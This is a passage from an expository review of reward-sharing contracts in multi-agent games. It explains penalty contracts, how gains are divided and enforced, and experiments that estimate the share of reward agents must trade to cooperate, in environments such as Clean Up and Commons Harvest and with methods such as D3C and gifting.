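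The theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will reach the outcomes it shows are possible, because refusing to negotiate can also be an equilibrium and the players still have to settle on one division among many. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as dividing the gain equally, and argue that players tend to avoid outcomes that are worse for all of them. *Alternate contracts for side payments*, a response to Jackson and Wilkie that also changes the timing, shows that two players who take turns making offers can sustain efficient outcomes of a certain type more easily than players who make them simultaneously.

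Geffner and colleagues also consider a simpler safeguard, a final vote in which any player can cancel all the promises. They call this unrealistic because it would let players annul other people's binding commitments. Such a veto is ordinary for a sharing contract, though, because nobody is bound until everyone has signed. An agent that dislikes the terms can therefore prevent the contract from taking effect. However, the others might still go ahead without the agent that refused, which is the difficulty the five contributors faced.

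### Penalties without payments

*Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) proposes contracts under which a player that defects loses something, but players pay each other nothing. In its example, two suspects each serve one year if neither confesses and five if both do. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten years. Confessing is dominant because it saves a suspect one year if the other stays silent and five if the other confesses. The suspects therefore agree beforehand that anyone who confesses will serve six extra years. Both then stay silent, so neither serves the extra time.

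The penalty only has to exceed the most that a player could gain by defecting. In the usual Prisoner's Dilemma, a penalty above 1 is enough. For a class of dilemmas with many players, Fligler proves that suitable penalties also prevent any group of players from gaining by defecting together, even if the group can redistribute its rewards. Fligler calls signing strictly dominant when the contract requires everyone's signature. "Weakly dominant" would be the more usual term because, as with a sharing contract, a signature changes nothing if somebody else refuses.

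Penalties have a clear advantage in large groups. In the fully mixed Prisoner's Dilemma with a hundred agents, sharing works only if each agent gives away more than 97 percent of its reward, but a penalty slightly above 1 is still enough. This part of the contract also doesn't need a common currency, because nobody else has to value what the defector loses. But somebody has to establish who defected and impose the penalty. If an agent defects by mistake, the penalty also makes the group poorer, while reward exchange would only move rewards from one member to another.

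### Dividing the gain

An agreement can benefit everyone and still fail because the agents disagree about who should get what. Willis and colleagues illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the first player's rewards are three times as large. They also slightly reduce that player's reward for defecting alone, so that cooperation always raises the total reward.

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
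|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 9, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First defects | just under 12, 0 | 3, 1 |

The first player would gain almost 3 by defecting against a cooperator and reduce the second player's reward by 3, so it can keep only about half of its own reward. The second player gives up 1 by cooperating and adds 9 to the first player's reward. If it keeps half of its own reward, it needs just 1/18 of the first player's reward to make up for the loss. After these transfers the players have 6 and 2, and the remaining 4 is excess reward, which all goes to the second player, so both end up with 6.

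The first player might object that its rewards are naturally three times as large. Willis and colleagues suggest that this player could propose a different contract, under which only the second player cooperates and the two divide the reward three to one. That would give them almost 9 and 3. The total would hardly change, and both would still be much better off than with no agreement.

The players could also have an additional party, which Willis and colleagues call the lawyer, collect the excess and distribute it by an agreed rule to those who cooperated. If the players want a ratio of two to one, the lawyer gives 2 to each, and they end up with 8 and 4. The first player gets back some of its own reward but isn't tempted to defect, because the lawyer gives defectors nothing. If it defected against a cooperator, it would keep just under 6 instead of 8.

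Willis and colleagues also mention the Shapley value, a standard measure of how much each member contributes to a group. For two players, it divides the gain from cooperating equally. Without an agreement, these players get 3 and 1. Cooperating raises their total by 8, from 4 to 12, so each should receive 4 more.

| Division | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 3 | 1 |
| Second player receives all the excess | 6 | 6 |
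| Equal gains (Shapley value) | 7 | 5 |
| Lawyer aims for two to one | 8 | 4 |
| Three to one | about 9 | about 3 |

Each of these divisions is better for both players than no agreement, so self-interest alone doesn't determine which one they choose. The lawyer can help carry out a division once the players have chosen it, but it has to know who cooperated, which reward transfer otherwise doesn't require. A simpler method is a fixed payment on signing. If the second player pays the first player 2 and they then share as in the second row, they also end up with 8 and 4. The payment doesn't depend on what they do later, so it leaves their incentives unchanged, but the second player must have 2 to pay before earning anything.

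### Enforcing the contract

When identical agents all cooperate, their payments cancel out. At s = 0.74 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each owes the other 0.78, so no money needs to change hands. Enforcement matters when one agent defects. A lone defector that pays its share ends up with 2.96, slightly less than the 3 it would have earned by cooperating, but if it refuses to pay, it keeps 4. To deter this, a defector that refuses to pay must lose more than 1 on average. If a court catches half of those who refuse, they must lose more than 2 when caught.

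Agents with unequal rewards may owe each other part of their reward even when everyone cooperates. In the game with tripled rewards, an even division requires the first player to hand over 3 of its 9 each time both cooperate. That player then has a reason to break the contract after cooperating as well as after defecting.

Willis and colleagues describe several ways to enforce an agreement to share but don't commit to one. Reputation or social pressure may be enough among agents who value being trusted. People and companies can use legal contracts and sue anyone who breaks them. Jackson and Wilkie point out that courts may not enforce a promise when the other party does nothing in return. This seems less likely to be a problem when all parties agree to share than when only one promises to.

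Smart contracts, which are programs that make payments when set conditions are met, can enforce an agreement without a court. They are most useful where the rewards are already digital, as with cryptocurrency. Artificial agents might also submit programs to act for them. These programs can inspect or simulate one another before play begins, so an agent could check that the other's program will pass on the agreed fraction. This would help only if the program controlled the reward, since an owner could still keep money that arrives in a separate account.

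All these methods still depend on each agent honestly reporting what it earned. Some kinds of concealment are easy to allow for. Suppose each agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can hide the 1 it gains by defecting but not the 3 it receives from a cooperator. A defector then keeps the whole 1, so each agent must receive more than a third of the other's reported reward to prefer cooperating, and the limit on s falls from 3/4 to 2/3.

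Concealing the benefits of cooperation does more damage, because the other agent is supposed to share in those benefits. If both agents report only half of what they earn, each must promise more than half of its reported reward to pass on the necessary quarter of its real reward. If they report less than a quarter, even giving away everything they report isn't enough.

Agents also have more reason to hide income when they must share more of it. At s = 0.74, an agent saves 0.26 for each unit of income it hides. In the fully mixed group of a hundred, it saves about 0.97. If auditors check one report in ten, the fine for each hidden unit, on top of the payment owed, must exceed about 2.3 in the first case and 8.7 in the second to deter hiding.

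## Simulations that measure the threshold in learning agents

Every threshold so far has come from a table of payoffs. No such table exists for a fishery or a polluted river, where an agent's income depends on thousands of small decisions by everyone. Researchers often model these situations as Markov games, and Willis and colleagues estimate s* for such games by experiment. They train computer agents to maximize only their own rewards, make them share more and more of those rewards, and record the level of sharing at which the agents start to cooperate.

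### Why the threshold has to be estimated

The formula for s* requires comparing cooperation with defection for every combination of the other agents' choices. In a Markov game, no single action counts as cooperating. Picking an apple does little harm when the tree is full, but picking the last one may end the harvest permanently. The comparison therefore has to be between policies, the rules agents use to turn what they see into actions, and there are far too many policies to compare. With eight possible actions at each of 2,000 steps, a single agent has 8²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of actions.

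Cooperation also comes in degrees, so Willis and colleagues measure it by the agents' total reward. They count agents as fully cooperating if this total is as high as that of agents trained with team reward, because cooperation is always dominant under team reward. They then look for the largest s at which agents fully cooperate.

Reaching that total once would show only that cooperation is possible at a given s. The threshold is meant to be the point where cooperation is best whatever the others do, and no experiment can test everything the others might do. Willis and colleagues instead start from conditions unfavourable to cooperation, using agents that have already learned to act selfishly alongside each other. If these agents begin to cooperate once they share enough reward, selfish behaviour is probably no longer stable at that level of sharing.

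### The procedure

The method has five steps:

1. Train one agent alone, then add others one at a time until the group is complete. Every agent keeps all of its own reward.
2. Introduce reward exchange and lower s in stages, training the same agents further at each stage.
3. Repeat the whole process five times with different random seeds, and average the total reward at the end of each stage.
4. Find the s with the highest average, and compare the others with it using Dunnett's test, a statistical test for comparing several groups with a single reference group.
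5. Take the largest s whose total is not significantly lower than the best, using a significance threshold of 0.1.

Each stage lasts 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, or 18 million steps. Training starts with one agent so that it can learn how the environment works before others make learning harder. The agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that shifts a policy towards actions that did better than expected, while limiting the size of each change. Each agent has its own neural network, so different agents can learn different roles.

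Over the stages, the ratio of an agent's stake in its own reward to its stake in each other agent's reward falls from 20:1 to 1:1. At 1:1, all agents share rewards equally, which is team reward. With n agents, a ratio of q:1 means each agent keeps a share s = q/(q + n − 1) of its own reward.

### Apples and a river

Willis and colleagues used three environments from Melting Pot, a set of simulated games for testing how agents treat each other. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples worth 1 each. Apples regrow faster when more remain in the patch, and a patch that loses its last apple never recovers. In the first phase of training, groups of two to four kept the patches alive in all five runs, but with five or more agents the harvest collapsed. The agent that picks an apple gets all of it, but everyone shares the loss of future apples, so each agent's share of that loss shrinks as the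 group grows.

In Clean Up, seven agents also pick apples, but the apples grow more slowly as a river becomes polluted and stop growing when pollution reaches 40 percent. Agents have to clean the river to keep the apples growing, but cleaning earns no direct reward and takes an agent away from the orchard.

The table shows the average total reward near the threshold. The p-values come from Dunnett's test, and a low p-value means chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall from the best level.

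| Own stake to each other agent's | s | Commons Harvest | p-value | Clean Up | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 0.33 | 295 | 0.01 | 3,646 | below 0.01 |
| 5:2 | 0.29 | 540 | best | 4,173 | 0.06 |
| 2:1 | 0.25 | 510 | 0.17 | 4,613 | best |
| 5:3 | 0.22 | 524 | 0.27 | 4,289 | 0.20 |

The estimate of s* is between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At s = 0.29, each agent keeps 5/17 of the reward from each apple it picks and passes 2/17 to each of the other six agents, so it gains 2.5 times as much from an apple it picks as from an apple that another agent picks.

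Sharing stopped the agents from destroying the orchard, but they still harvested it poorly. Seven sharing agents collected less in total than a single agent alone in the orchard. Under team reward, all seven would have earned more if six had waited in an empty corner while the seventh picked the apples. The method measures success against the best that these agents learned to do, which can be well below the best possible.

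In recordings from one run of Clean Up, before the three agents shared rewards, they cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left when apples appeared and returned only after pollution had stopped the apples growing. After training with reward exchange, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples, getting its reward from its share of the others' harvest.

An agent that only cleans can get nearly as many apples as one that picks them. At s = 0.25, each of the seven agents keeps a quarter of the apples it picks and passes an eighth to each of the others. If six agents pick equal amounts and the seventh only cleans, the cleaner gets 12.5 percent of all the apples and each picker gets 14.6 percent.

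### Schelling diagrams and the mushroom game

To check whether an environment is a social dilemma at all, Willis and colleagues draw a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It shows what an agent earns by cooperating and by defecting, depending on how many of the others cooperate. For the earlier public goods game, in which five players have $1 each and the fund doubles contributions, the two lines would run through these points:

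| Number of others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player contributes | $0.40 | $0.80 | $1.20 | $1.60 | $2.00 |
| Player keeps the dollar | $1.00 | $1.40 | $1.80 | $2.20 | $2.60 |

The payoffs in the lower row are always 60 cents higher, so each player is tempted to defect. But everyone gets $2.00 if all contribute and only $1.00 if nobody does. The group's total also rises by $1 with every contributor, so the game meets all three conditions for a social dilemma. When all agents are in the same position, these numbers are enough to calculate s*. A contributor gives up $0.60 and the others gain $1.60 in total, so s* is 1.6/(1.6 + 4 × 0.6) = 0.4, the same as k/n.

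In a Markov game, the experimenter has to choose which policies count as cooperating and defecting. For the two apple games, Willis and colleagues took defectors from a run without sharing and cooperators from a run at s*, then ran 225 episodes for each possible mixture. In Commons Harvest, total reward rose with every additional cooperator, but an agent always earned more by defecting. Clean Up was also a social dilemma, and its total reward jumped between one and two cooperators because a single cleaner can't keep up with the pollution.

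Clean Up also meets the older definition of a social dilemma when people play it. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) includes a Schelling diagram drawn from human play. Participants who cleaned less than the rest of their group earned more, but groups that cleaned more collected more apples.

The third environment, Externality Mushrooms, appears from its rules to be a dilemma, and *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes it as one. Five agents eat mushrooms of different colours. A red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it, a green one gives 2, split equally among all five, and a blue one gives 3, split among the other four. Orange mushrooms destroy red ones. Sharing did not raise the total reward, which fell slightly as s decreased, even though the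 rules suggest that selfish agents would eat red mushrooms and that sharing would make them switch.

The Schelling diagram may explain this. It shows that the total reward was highest when one of the five agents defected, so the game fails the condition that cooperation must always raise the total. Green mushrooms were also the better choice even for a selfish agent, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

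A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that eating one mushroom leads to k more of its colour, each of which goes to a random agent. A red mushroom is then worth 1 + 0.2k to the agent that eats it, and a green one is worth 0.4 + 0.4k. The green one is worth more if k is greater than 3.

Agents that trained in the full group from the start failed to discover this and ate almost only red mushrooms. The benefit of a green mushroom arrives much later, when others eat its successors, so the agents didn't connect it with their own choice. An agent that starts alone gets the full 2 from a green mushroom immediately, so it learns to prefer green and continues to do so as the group grows.

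### Why an equal split can do worse

Willis and colleagues checked their estimates by taking agents that had only trained alone and putting them directly into a full group at a fixed s. Without sharing, the agents did not learn to cooperate in either apple game. They did learn to cooperate at s* and with team reward, and total reward was higher at s*. In theory, team reward should do at least as well, because it gives every agent the group's objective.

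Willis and colleagues suggest that learning explains the difference. An agent has to work out which of its actions led to a reward (the credit assignment problem), and this is harder when most of its income comes from what others do. If the harvests of all seven agents vary independently and by the same amount, an agent's own harvest accounts for 14 percent of the variation in its income under team reward, 40 percent at s = 0.25 and 51 percent at s = 0.29.

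A related problem is the lazy agent, which receives plenty of reward from the others' work and never learns to contribute. Unlike an ordinary free-rider, a lazy agent under team reward would get more reward by working. If it keeps a larger share of its own reward, the benefit of working is easier to detect.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference in the version of Clean Up in *SocialJax*, their faster set of similar environments. The average return was 0 without sharing, 1,780 at s = 0.25 and 970 with team reward. However, team reward gave the highest average in five of the nine environments, so letting agents keep more of their own reward is not generally better. It seems to help most in games such as Clean Up, where agents have to learn two different jobs.

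Earlier experiments gave agents a concern for others instead of a contract. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) assigned each agent a preferred division of reward between itself and the others, expressed as an angle. An angle of 0 degrees means the agent gets everything, 45 degrees means an equal division, and 90 degrees means the others get everything. The agent loses utility when the actual division differs from its preference.

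In McKee and colleagues' version of Clean Up, uniform populations earned −10 at 0 degrees, 1 at 45 degrees and 564 at 90 degrees. Mixed populations with an average of 75 degrees earned 1,939. McKee and colleagues observe that some agents in uniform populations often do the work for everyone, whatever the others in their group are doing. Diversity may have prevented this, but these figures don't isolate the effect of diversity, because none of the uniform populations had an angle of 75 degrees.

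Whether specialisation is a success depends on the task. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in Clean Up with a cleaning tool that failed half the time. Under team reward, one agent cleaned and the other only picked apples in all ten runs. Wei and colleagues then gave each agent a weight of 0.3 on its own reward and 0.7 on the other's, combined with a strong dislike of inequality. Both agents cleaned in nine of the ten runs, and the total reward per step rose from 0.18 to 0.31.

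Much of the effect came from the agents' dislike of inequality. With the settings for this test, an agent values 5 apples each at 5, all 10 for itself at only 0.02, and all 10 for its partner at 1.7. Fixed transfers can't create such a preference, because under them the value of an additional apple doesn't depend on who already has more. In a separate test of the weights, both agents cleaned more as the weight on their own reward fell, but at very low weights they divided the work much less equally.

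Predators can catch more prey by dividing the work. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui et al. trained simulated predators to catch a prey that was faster than they were. When only the predator that made the catch received a reward, two predators both chased the prey. When both received a reward for any catch, one chased while the other blocked the escape route, and they caught the prey more often. With three predators, sharing the reward made little difference, perhaps because even selfish predators could trap the prey against the boundary.

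### Cooperation above the threshold

In the same check, Willis and colleagues also trained agents at an s slightly above the estimated range. These agents learned to cooperate too, but more slowly. This result can be consistent with the estimate, because learning to cooperate is easier for agents that have not yet learned to be selfish than for agents that must abandon selfish habits.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, study agents that choose the best action given how likely they think their partner is to hunt the stag, and revise this belief after seeing what the partner does. Two such agents end up hunting together if both start out confident enough, and separately if both start out too doubtful. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the range of starting beliefs that leads to hunting together grows as either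 agent puts more weight on the other's reward.

In the Stag Hunt from earlier sections, an agent that keeps a fraction s under reward exchange will hunt the stag if it thinks the probability that its partner will too is above (3s − 2)/2. The required probability is 50 percent without sharing, 20 percent at s = 0.8, and zero at s* = 2/3. Agents can learn to cooperate above s* if they start out confident enough that their partner will hunt the stag, and below s* they cooperate from any starting point. New agents in Commons Harvest and Clean Up may similarly have started with policies favourable enough for them to learn to cooperate.

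In Peysakhovich and Lerer's simulated Stag Hunts, one agent that cared about its partner was almost as effective as two. In groups of five, one such agent could still make a large difference if the others interacted only with it. When everyone interacted with everyone else, even several such agents sometimes failed to get the group to cooperate.

### How firm the estimates are

The boundary in Clean Up depends on the statistical threshold. At s = 0.29 the p-value was 0.06, so the usual threshold of 0.05 would raise the estimate to between 0.29 and 0.33, the same range as in Commons Harvest. At that level the agents earned 90 percent of the best total. Someone who dislikes sharing might accept this loss more readily than someone who wants the cleanest possible river.

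Guo and colleagues set the threshold at the least sharing that reaches 95 percent of the best average, without using significance tests. This rule gives 0.29 for Commons Harvest and 0.25 for Clean Up when applied to the totals of Willis and colleagues, the same as the original method. The total drops much more steeply in Commons Harvest, to 55 percent of the best at s = 0.33, so the boundary there depends less on the rule.

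A more serious concern is that lower values of s always come later in training. Agents at s = 0.29 have trained for 18 million more steps than they had at 0.33, so some of the improvement could come from the extra practice instead of the extra sharing. Holding some groups at 0.33 for another stage would test this directly. The five runs of Commons Harvest also varied widely at s = 0.33 (mean 295, standard deviation 171), which suggests that some groups had already recovered while others had not. Willis and colleagues acknowledge that longer training or more runs might change the results slightly.

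The selfish start can also make the estimate too low or too high. Just below the true threshold, cooperation yields only slightly more reward than defection, and agents may not detect such a small advantage amid the randomness of the game, which would make the estimate too low. If agents happened to escape from a selfish equilibrium that was still stable, for instance because several of them tried cooperating at the same time, the estimate would be too high.

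### The game or the learner

The original s* is a property of the game, but the estimate also depends on how agents learn, so the two can differ. Coins, one of Guo and colleagues' environments, is simple enough that we can compare them. Two agents collect coins of two colours. An agent gets 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2.

An agent that leaves such a coin alone gives up 1 and saves the other agent a loss of 2, or makes it 3 better off if the other agent then collects the coin. The formula therefore gives a limit on s between 2/3 and 3/4. In the simulations, the average return was 93 at s = 0.8 but 162 at s = 2/3, close to the 164 with team reward. The learning agents here changed their behaviour near the calculated limit.

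The more complicated environments have no such calculation to compare with. For a selection of environments, the table gives the largest s that Guo and colleagues tested and found to meet their 95 percent rule.

| Environment | Agents | Return without sharing | Return with team reward | Largest sufficient s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 2 | 39 | 164 | 0.67 |
| Coop Mining | 6 | 446 | 726 | 0.44 |
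| Mushrooms | 5 | 232 | 398 | 0.33 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0 | 970 | 0.25 |
| Gift Refinement | 5 | 105 | 505 | 0.20 |
| Harvest: Open | 7 | 67 | 420 | 0.14 |

The result agrees with that of Willis and colleagues for Clean Up, but not for Harvest: Open, the counterpart of Commons Harvest. In Harvest: Open, agents that kept a quarter of their reward achieved only two thirds of the best return, and they needed a fully equal split to meet the 95 percent rule. The two versions of Harvest have different layouts, and Guo and colleagues did not use the procedure of starting with selfish agents and then lowering s in stages, so either the game or the training could explain the difference in results.

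The mushroom game shows the same ambiguity more clearly. Sharing raised the average return from 232 to as much as 415 in Guo and colleagues' version but brought no gain in Willis and colleagues' version. The rules differ, since red mushrooms in Guo and colleagues' newer version can grow back whatever colour an agent eats. But the agents in that version also had no time alone to learn the value of green mushrooms. If that is why they kept eating red ones, sharing solved a learning problem rather than a conflict of interest.

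A different learning algorithm could therefore give a different s* for the same environment. This may not matter much for a contract between agents of a known type, because the contract has to work for those agents, whatever their weaknesses. It matters more when s* is meant to describe a fishery, because fishing companies don't learn the way PPO agents do.

More capable agents face the same conflicts. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent language models in variants of Clean Up and Commons Harvest with hidden rules. Five copies of the same model played together for five rounds, and each saw only its own reward. In Clean Up, with nearly every model, fewer agents did most of the river cleaning as the rounds went on. In Commons Harvest, every team ate the last apple before the round ended.

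Claude Opus 5.5 kept the orchard alive much longer than the other models by waiting for apples to regrow. From the third round on, however, almost all of its copies noted that holding back didn't benefit them because the others would take the apples anyway. Recognising this did not help them escape the dilemma. Because these agents shared no rewards, the experiment doesn't show how much of its own harvest each could have kept under a contract.

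## Simulations in which agents set their own shares

Willis and colleagues chose how much their agents shared and raised the amount in stages. OpenAI Five, a team of five programs that learned to play the video game Dota 2, had a sharing setting called "team spirit" that its developers also raised during training. According to Gemp and colleagues' formula for this setting, each program kept 76 percent of its own reward at first, and the five split rewards equally by the end. Since 2020, researchers have also built systems in which agents work out how much to share without being told the threshold.

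### Learning a sharing matrix

In D3C, Gemp and colleagues' method from 2022, agents learn a transfer matrix while they learn how to act. The method works with losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Row i of the matrix shows who bears agent i's loss, and agent i alone controls that row. Learning proceeds in four steps:

1. Each agent starts by keeping 99 percent of its own loss and spreading the other 1 percent equally over the rest. It can't start at 100 percent because each update multiplies the fractions, and a fraction of zero would stay at zero.
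2. The agents adjust their behaviour, each trying to reduce the mixture of losses it now bears.
3. Each agent estimates how inefficient the group is becoming. Calculating the price of anarchy for a whole game is usually impractical, so D3C estimates it only over the short step from the group's current behaviour to its next. Over such a step, the agent whose loss grows fastest sets an approximate upper limit on the price of anarchy. If that loss grows from 10 to 10.5, the limit is 1.05. If no loss grows, it is 1.
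4. An agent whose loss is falling leaves its row alone. An agent whose loss is rising changes its row in the direction that should slow the rise.

Agents can calculate that direction only if they know how every loss depends on everyone's behaviour. In the more complicated simulations, an agent instead makes a small random change to its row and keeps the change for several rounds of training. If the agent's return falls, it moves the row the opposite way.

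This can lead to cooperation because agents try to reduce any loss they bear. If agent 2's defection hurts agent 1, agent 1 can pass more of its loss to agent 2, which then has a reason to do less harm. Gemp and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can force such exchanges on each other, and that a market would also need a negotiation stage where agents could opt out. D3C is therefore a way to search for a good matrix, but it doesn't show that self-interested agents would agree to the one it finds.

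### How well D3C agents cooperate

The first test was a road network that four drivers could each cross in 65 minutes. After a shortcut was added, each driver had an incentive to take it, but when all four did, the time rose to 80 minutes. Selfish learners settled on 80 minutes, while D3C agents came close to the lowest possible total travel time.

In the second test, ten players each chose how much to cooperate with each of the other nine. Each player loses 9 if everyone defects and 8.1 at the best outcome. D3C agents consistently reached the best outcome over 1,000 runs. As in the tragedy of the commons, the optimum requires players to split their losses exactly equally. Players who each kept half of their own loss would still get 80 percent of the possible reduction in loss.

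If only five of the ten players in the same game take part by using D3C and the others always defect, the formulas of Gemp and colleagues give a loss of 8.2 for each participant and 9.8 for each outsider. The outsiders do worse than if everyone defected because the participants cooperate only with one another. This is much more favourable to participants than the public goods game, where outsiders benefited from every contribution.

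In Trust-Your-Brother, a predator chases two prey around a table, and the prey it is chasing can escape only if the other moves out of the way. A prey loses 0.01 when it moves and 1 when it is next to the predator. D3C agents came close to the best total return, and each ended up giving the other's reward more weight than its own. They probably needed to share far less. If one prey can spare the other a loss of 1 by losing 0.01 itself, it will do so as long as each keeps less than about 99 percent of its own reward.

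The matrices that D3C finds are examples of sufficient sharing, but they give little information about s* or g* because D3C doesn't search for the largest share that agents can keep. Gemp and colleagues included an optional penalty on agents for moving away from their own losses, but set it to zero in most of the experiments. Without the penalty, agents have no particular reason to take back a share once their losses stop rising.

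The method did find a targeted arrangement in a simulated election between two parties with two candidates each. Each candidate kept about 46 percent of its own loss, passed about 46 percent to its party colleague and gave about 4 percent to each opponent, even though the candidates had not been told who belonged to which party.

Cooperation was less stable in Coins, where two agents are tempted to pick up coins even when this takes more reward from the other agent than it gives them. Total return approached that of fully cooperative agents, but the agents switched between cooperation and defection under various settings. In the run that Gemp and colleagues show in detail, both agents put more weight on their own rewards while they were defecting. An agreement that lets its members reduce how much they share at any time may be prone to such relapses.

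In Clean Up with five agents, D3C agents earned higher total and individual returns than selfish learners. Agents trained directly to maximise the total always split into three that ate apples and two that cleaned and earned nothing, whereas D3C agents took turns. These returns are measured before sharing, so the two cleaners would have received as much as the others if a contract had actually split the rewards equally. In HarvestPatch, another game about preserving apples, D3C improved on selfish learning only slowly.

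Gemp and colleagues also give a case where the method fails even if agents start with an equal split. Two players can reach a total loss of −1 or −0.75 by coordinating on different pairs of actions. From random starting points, they end up at the worse pair, with a loss of −0.75, three times in seven. They stay there because neither can improve the total by changing alone, which is also why the three drivers in the earlier congestion example were stuck.

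### Trading stakes in each other's rewards

*Stochastic Market Games* (Schmid, Belzner and colleagues, 2022) borrows the idea of a stock market, letting agents offer to buy or sell shares while they play. When a buyer's offer matches a seller's, the buyer receives a fixed dividend from the seller's later rewards. In a second type of market, an agent names an action and pays another agent a set price for taking it.

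Their Prisoner's Dilemma experiment used the second type, so it isn't evidence about reward sharing. It worked only with a price of −1.9, which in effect lets an agent fine its partner for defecting. Schmid and colleagues tested shares in two simulations with up to 16 agents, and agents with one of the two markets earned the highest return in every setting. One simulation, Refinery, is a fairly easy test. A refiner can consume a raw resource for a reward of 0.02 or refine it so that another agent can consume it for a reward of 5. With 16 agents sharing equally, each could keep up to 94 percent of its reward and a refiner would still earn more by refining.

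In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) tried several sharing rules in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs are the same as in the example from Christoffersen and colleagues: −1 each if both cooperate, −2 each if both defect, 0 for a lone defector and −3 for a lone cooperator.

| Rule | How long a share lasts | Total per round after learning |
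|---|---|---|
| No sharing | – | −4 |
| Equal split imposed on both agents | permanently | −2 |
| Both choose in each round whether to split equally | one round | −4 |
| Agents trade shares of 50 percent | until both agree to trade back | −2 |
| Agents trade shares of 10 percent | until both agree to trade back | −2 |

The third rule failed because an agent could defect and refuse to share at the same time. If its partner cooperates and offers to share, an agent gets 0 by defecting and refusing, −1 by cooperating, and −1.5 by defecting and sharing. Under the trading rules, an agent that had exchanged shares couldn't take them back without its partner's consent. The agents still drifted towards mutual defection at first and took a long time to learn to cooperate.

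Kölle and colleagues found that when agents traded shares 10 percent at a time, they seemed to stop returning to defection once each held about 40 percent of its own reward and 60 percent of the other's. The theoretical threshold, s*, is higher, at 2/3, because an agent that cooperates gives up 1 and the other gains 2. In steps of 10 percent, each agent could therefore keep 60 percent of its own reward.

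Learning agents have good reasons to stop lower. At 60 percent, cooperating is better than defecting by only 0.2, and a single trade in the wrong direction takes the pair past the threshold. At 40 percent, the advantage is 0.8 and crossing the threshold takes three such trades. The extra sharing also doesn't reduce the agents' rewards, because two cooperators each get −1 whatever fraction they keep. The 40 percent figure therefore doesn't contradict the theory, but it would be a poor estimate of how much the agents could have kept.

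Kölle and colleagues also tried a version of Clean Up with two agents. Once, at the start of each episode, each agent proposed a percentage of its reward to keep, and the higher proposal applied to both. An agent could therefore offer to share without the risk of being the only one to do so. The agents learned to divide the work, with one cleaning and the other picking apples. But their joint reward reached only about 11, and Kölle and colleagues were unsure whether it would stay there.

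Without sharing, these agents earned very little. But when Gemp and colleagues trained selfish agents on the same kind of small map with a different algorithm, those agents came close to the best total without sharing. Results on this map may therefore reflect the learning algorithm as much as the agreement.

### Gifts and learned incentives

In 2020, Lupu and Precup introduced gifting, an extra action that lets an agent send reward to another agent. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes two forms of gifting. In the zero-sum form, the giver loses the reward it sends. In the budget form, gifts come from a fixed allowance for each episode, so they add new reward to the game.

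Only the zero-sum form resembles reward transfer. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) prove that with this form of gifting, an agent in a game played once always does better by keeping the gift. Giving lowers its reward by the full amount and cannot change what the others do, since everyone acts at the same time. No agent therefore gives anything in a pure-strategy equilibrium, and gifting adds no new pure-strategy equilibria.

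Gifts can still affect which equilibrium agents reach while they are learning. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Stag Hunts where hunting together pays 2 each, foraging always pays 1, and hunting alone brings a penalty. Agents could give each other 10 at a time. A hunter that happened to receive a gift lost less from hunting alone, so it was less likely to learn to avoid hunting. The table shows how often agents ended up hunting together in 1,024 runs.

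| Reward for hunting alone | Without gifting | With gifting |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifting helped when hunting was risky, but about four in five pairs still learned to forage. When the risk was low, gifting slightly hurt, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the extra actions agents had to explore. Reward exchange couldn't guarantee success in these games either. A lone hunter lowers the total reward, so even an equal split doesn't make hunting the best reply to a forager, and the games aren't social dilemmas as Willis and colleagues define them.

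Agents might give more if they could foresee how a gift would change the recipient's behaviour. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a second neural network that decides how much reward to send the others after seeing what they do. The agent trains this network to increase its own reward from the game, accounting for how a payment will change what the recipient learns. In Clean Up, one agent specialised in cleaning while the other picked most of the apples and paid it. Ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly at setting payments because their benefit appears only in later episodes. Gemp and colleagues point out that the method has demanding requirements. Each agent needs access to the others' policies, and the payments are newly created reward, limited only by a penalty for giving.

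### One commitment or a decision at every step

*Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives each agent one policy for acting and another that sets the fractions of reward it passes to its neighbours. The second policy can run more slowly, holding the fractions fixed for a set number of steps, which falls between signing a contract once and making a new decision at every step. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), each agent sets a new fraction for every co-player at every step. The fractions still add up to one, so the agents in effect rewrite the transfer matrix throughout the game.

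Agents that set their shares frequently can respond to change. Suppose two agents in the usual Prisoner's Dilemma have agreed to keep 70 percent each, and the reward for defecting then rises from 1 to 2. The limit on s falls from 3/4 to 3/5, so the contract no longer secures cooperation, but the agents could restore it by moving to 55 percent. Agents could also stop paying a partner that has broken down, or pay a cleaner only while it cleans.

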